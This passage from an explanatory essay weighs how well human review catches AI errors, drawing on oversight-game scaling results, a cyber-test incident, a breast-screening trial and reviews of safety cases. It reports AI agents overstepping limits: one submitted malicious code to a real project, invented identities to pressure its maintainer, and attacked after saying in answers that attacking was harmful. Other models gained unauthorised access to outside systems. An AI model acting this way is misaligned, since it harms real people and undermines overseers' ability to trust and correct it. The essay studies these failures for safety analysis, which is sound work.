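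How much this matters depends on why the reviewer missed the error. If the work was too long to read, or the relevant fact was buried in a document, splitting the task can remove the blind spot. The dispute about the software library is an example, since anyone can read a version number. But some judgements do not get easier as they get smaller. A debate about whether a new AI system is safe might depend on how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one. That is already a single question, and Bowkis and colleagues object that subtasks like it would still require the flawed judgement that decomposition was meant to avoid.

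The person judging also depends on the debaters to point out the error. If one debater noticed that ten questions about gardening had replaced a question about deception, it could say so, and the judge would probably see the problem at once. But if both debaters overlook the same error, they will not argue about it. In the trials by Carro and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, the same model played both sides. Using models from different companies might help, though probably less than one would hope, since such models also share many mistakes.

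### A widening gap in ability

Most of these trials compared one or a few pairs of debaters and judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to estimate how oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and opponent grows. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which an opponent tries to get past an overseer. They then fitted lines relating each model's skill at a game to its general ability, as measured by its Chatbot Arena rating.

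Both kinds of rating use the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win:

**overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))**

The overseer wins half the time when both sides have equal ratings in the game, and about 9% of the time when its rating is 400 points lower. The same gap in general ability can have a larger or smaller effect, depending on how much general ability helps each side in the game.

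Engels and colleagues also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks an even stronger one, and so on. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, all five will succeed only 59% of the time. The table gives the estimated chance of success for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

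| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Success generally falls further as the gap widens. Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, so oversight has almost stopped working, even though debate seems to do far better than the other games. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better at debate, while more capable debaters became no better at persuading them of a wrong answer.

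These percentages are extrapolations. In the backdoor games, even the strongest attackers won only about half the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10% comes from extending the fitted lines to stronger attackers. More capable attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid working backdoors better. The estimates are therefore better evidence of the direction of the trend than of the chance that any real safeguard will fail.

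No people played in any of the games. In such a chain, a person would check only the weakest model directly and would have to trust each later model's judgement of the next. A mistake near the top of the chain might never reach a human reviewer.

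## What deployed systems and incidents show

In most of the trials described so far, researchers chose the questions or planted the errors. Outside the laboratory, where nobody controls either, reviewers have sometimes stopped serious failures that nothing else had stopped. One such case, from July 2026, counts against the argument.

### The code that a maintainer refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what new AI systems can do, including what attackers could do with them. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which AI agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately given the agents access to the real internet and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous behaviour.

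In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5, a model available only by invitation, and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who was also suspicious of the code opened it only in a sealed environment built for such code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

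The stakes were high because malicious code in a public project can reach everyone who uses it, and the agent was actively trying to get its work approved. The case shows that people can catch a capable AI's harmful actions, so the argument against human review cannot rest on the claim that they never do.

The maintainer had advantages that many reviewers lack. The code came from strangers, whom maintainers of public projects have good reason to be wary of. In the experiments where people overlooked AI errors, they mostly believed that a competent system was helping them. An agent working openly inside a company, on a task a manager had assigned, would not arouse the same suspicion. One refusal is also weak evidence of the catch rate, because a reviewer who catches only half of such attempts would still have a 50% chance of refusing the first.

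The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody at AISI noticed it until 28 July, when a general security monitor flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Staff then quickly found the malicious code and shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. They had missed the behaviour earlier because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. This wasn't a shared blind spot, since people recognised the problem as soon as they looked.

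AISI credits good practice and human judgement with preventing the worst outcomes, but writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent. It is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, so that safety depends less on the next maintainer's vigilance.

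### What the agent said about its targets

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces a follow-up investigation of this behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated responses, so the models' actions could not reach the real internet.

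The researchers restarted the task from a summary of the agent's earlier work and edited that summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such edits, when asked directly, Mythos 5 usually said that continuing would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would do harm.

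This weakens the case for overseeing an agent by questioning it. A reviewer who asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer would have received a sensible answer and might reasonably have concluded that the model would not attack.

Reading the agent's reasoning is not a reliable check either. Depending on the model, agents reasoned explicitly about harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs that contained an attack. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have one too. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

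The maintainer judged the code and the accounts' behaviour, and not seeing any of this reasoning may have helped. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters who read an AI's rationale accepted a deceptive message that all the unassisted raters had caught.

The replays have limits. The researchers put the evidence and the warning in a summary, whereas an operator would normally put such a warning in the instructions, which a model might follow more reliably. They also had to exclude OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. A later Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never continued the attack, but it reasoned more often that it might be in an alignment test, which may partly explain its good behaviour.

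### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening provides much better evidence about routine work, because researchers can follow thousands of cases and find out later what was missed. Researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the ordinary kind, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. In the other, an AI system first scored the mammograms for risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. These radiologists could see the AI's results, but they still decided whom to recall for more tests.

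| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Some of the additional cancers might never have made the woman ill, so finding more of them is not enough to show a benefit. The last two rows matter more for the argument about human review, because cancers that surface between screenings, called *interval cancers*, include the ones that the AI and the radiologist both missed. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could easily be chance, but the trial showed that screening with AI was not substantially worse by this measure.

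In the 2004 mammography experiments, readers recalled fewer of the cancers a program had left unmarked when they could see its prompts. The same effect may have occurred in the Swedish trial, but if so, it did not cancel out the AI's contribution. The trial compared two complete ways of organising screening, so it cannot show how many of the AI's misses the radiologists caught. It does show that a well-designed combination of people and AI can be safe enough to use even if the human check is imperfect.

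The trial could establish this because cancer eventually becomes apparent. A woman whose tumour was missed may find a lump a year later, and a biopsy then provides ground truth. This feedback is imperfect, because some interval cancers grew only after the screening and some missed cancers grow too slowly to surface before the next screening. It is also slow, since the researchers had to wait about two years. But it lets a screening programme detect a shared blind spot without anyone having to anticipate the error.

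In cancer screening, interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening, can reveal what both the AI and the human reader missed. Many uses of AI have no such later check. If an AI and a recruiter both wrongly reject a job applicant, no later test will show the mistake. Software errors often surface as crashes or complaints, but one that gives a small number of customers the wrong balance may go unnoticed. If reviewers wrongly conclude that a new AI system does not secretly pursue its own goals, the first evidence of their mistake could be the disaster that the review was supposed to prevent.

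### How developers oversee coding agents

Software developers were among the first people to supervise AI agents every day. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them about how they do it. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents daily.

The developers did much of their oversight before there was anything to review. They configured an agent in advance, worked out a plan with it, watched it work and then examined the result. Configuring and planning well makes the final check less important, which weakens the argument against human review as the final safeguard. For example, a developer who gives an agent no access to the live customer database does not have to rely on a final check to stop the agent from erasing it.

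Developers had difficulty reviewing code that agents had written, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

This habit is understandable, but it lets through any error that the tests don't cover, such as the refund bug in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. If the agent also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding of the task into both the code and the tests.

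The interviews cannot show how often such errors get through, because developers can't report bugs they never noticed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, partly because confidentiality agreements made people elsewhere reluctant to talk. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have more trouble, which is plausible, but they did not interview any for comparison.

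### An untested premise about human oversight

People also review the arguments that AI companies make for the safety of their systems. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims that its developers had not intended:

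1. To cause severe harm in this way, an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So it cannot cause severe harm in this way.

The requirement for such exceptional stealth also depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. By this reasoning, if a company's normal checks stop all but the most skilled human saboteurs, they should also stop an AI less skilled than those saboteurs.

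Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining DeepMind's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) reports that DeepMind gave no real evidence for the premise about people. DeepMind had labelled its support "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat model, worked example or case study. They found a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees has historically been enough, and they describe the argument as an intuitive analogy.

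Two incidents show that a single change can do serious damage without anyone hiding anything, if it gets past the ordinary checks and has access to something important. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, faulty code installed by the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

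Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind elsewhere describes severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and someone could argue that even the CrowdStrike failure doesn't meet that description. Both incidents were accidents, and they don't show how many other dangerous changes the same checks had stopped. But if an innocent mistake can get through, a deliberately harmful change that looks like one might get through as well, and that is enough to put the burden of proof back on DeepMind.

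The review is a small success for human review. The reviewers found that a premise had very little support, and they did not have to be more capable than Gemini, or even run it, to do so. They were much less able to check the rest of the case, because DeepMind's paper did not specify which teams would use the model or what oversight would apply to them, and the reviewers had only limited contact with the company. Outsiders can often notice that evidence is missing by reading carefully, but they need access to the system and its records to find out that evidence is wrong.

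### Whether the methods would notice a higher risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a longer argument of this type, which assesses the danger from *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The company concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low, but acknowledged that its models might be better at covert action, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed.

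Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this assessment for METR, which evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

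This last doubt matters most for the argument about human review. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests catch 95% of such problems, a clean result reduces the chance to about 0.6%. If they catch only 30%, a clean result reduces it only to about 7%. Reviewers would see a model that passed every test in both cases, so they couldn't tell how much the result should reassure them without knowing the tests' catch rate, which is the figure METR doubted.

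METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic will also weaken as models become more capable. A reviewer who cannot rule out hidden aims can still be fairly sure that a weak system will not cause a catastrophe, but with a strong system has to depend on the safeguards and the evidence of alignment that METR found unconvincing.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess Anthropic's reasoning but not check the underlying data. The internal version contained examples, withheld from the public one, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but according to METR, it redacted nothing and no conclusion changed.

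### Why incident counts cannot give a catch rate

Supporters of human review can point to the maintainer who refused the malicious code, and critics can point to the invented legal citations that got past a court. Such incidents don't show how often reviewers succeed, because people can report only errors somebody eventually noticed.

Incident counts don't show what share of an AI's errors reviewers catch. If reviewers at one company catch 20 of its AI's 25 serious errors and reviewers at another catch 20 of 200, both companies will report 20 incidents as long as the missed errors stay hidden, even though their catch rates are 80% and 10%. If the second company then stops looking, it will report no incidents and appear safer than the first. A rise in reported incidents is also ambiguous, since it may mean that AI systems are behaving worse or that people are watching them more closely.

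Most successful catches also go unreported. A programmer who quickly corrects an agent's mistake does not write an incident report. The public knows about the maintainer's refusal because AISI reviewed the agent's activity and published its findings. The public record therefore leaves out many routine catches as well as undiscovered misses, and we cannot assume that these omissions cancel out. It also over-represents dramatic cases of both kinds.

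An incident can stay hidden even from people who are looking for it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 records of model activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of relevant records. Staff came across those records in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

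Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. AISI has also been searching its old records, and had scanned about 40,000 for similar behaviour by the time it disclosed the incident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

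Two searches can in principle reveal how much both of them missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch:

**estimated total = (number found by the first search × number found by the second) / number found by both**

If one search finds 20 incidents, another finds 25, and 10 appear in both, the estimated total is 50. Together, the searches found 35, so about 15 remain undiscovered.

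This works only if the searches are independent. If both tend to find the obvious incidents and miss the subtle ones, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low, which is the covariance problem again. Anthropic's figures would give an estimate of four incidents, all of them already found. But Anthropic knew about all four when it began the second search, and it used an AI model to look for misconduct by models of the same family. The first scan also looked only for signs of internet access. The result is good evidence that blatant cases of this kind are rare in Anthropic's records, but very little evidence about misconduct that leaves no such trace.

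An organisation can estimate its reviewers' catch rate more accurately by re-examining a random sample of the work they approved. Suppose reviewers caught 1,500 errors and approved 100,000 outputs. If a second team thoroughly checks 1,000 of the approved outputs and finds 10 errors, then about 1,000 errors got through, and the catch rate is about 60%. This takes a good deal of expert time, but nobody has to invent errors in advance or wait for errors to cause visible damage.

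The calculated catch rate will be too high if the second team shares some of the first team's blind spots, a problem that also affects a benchmark's answer key.
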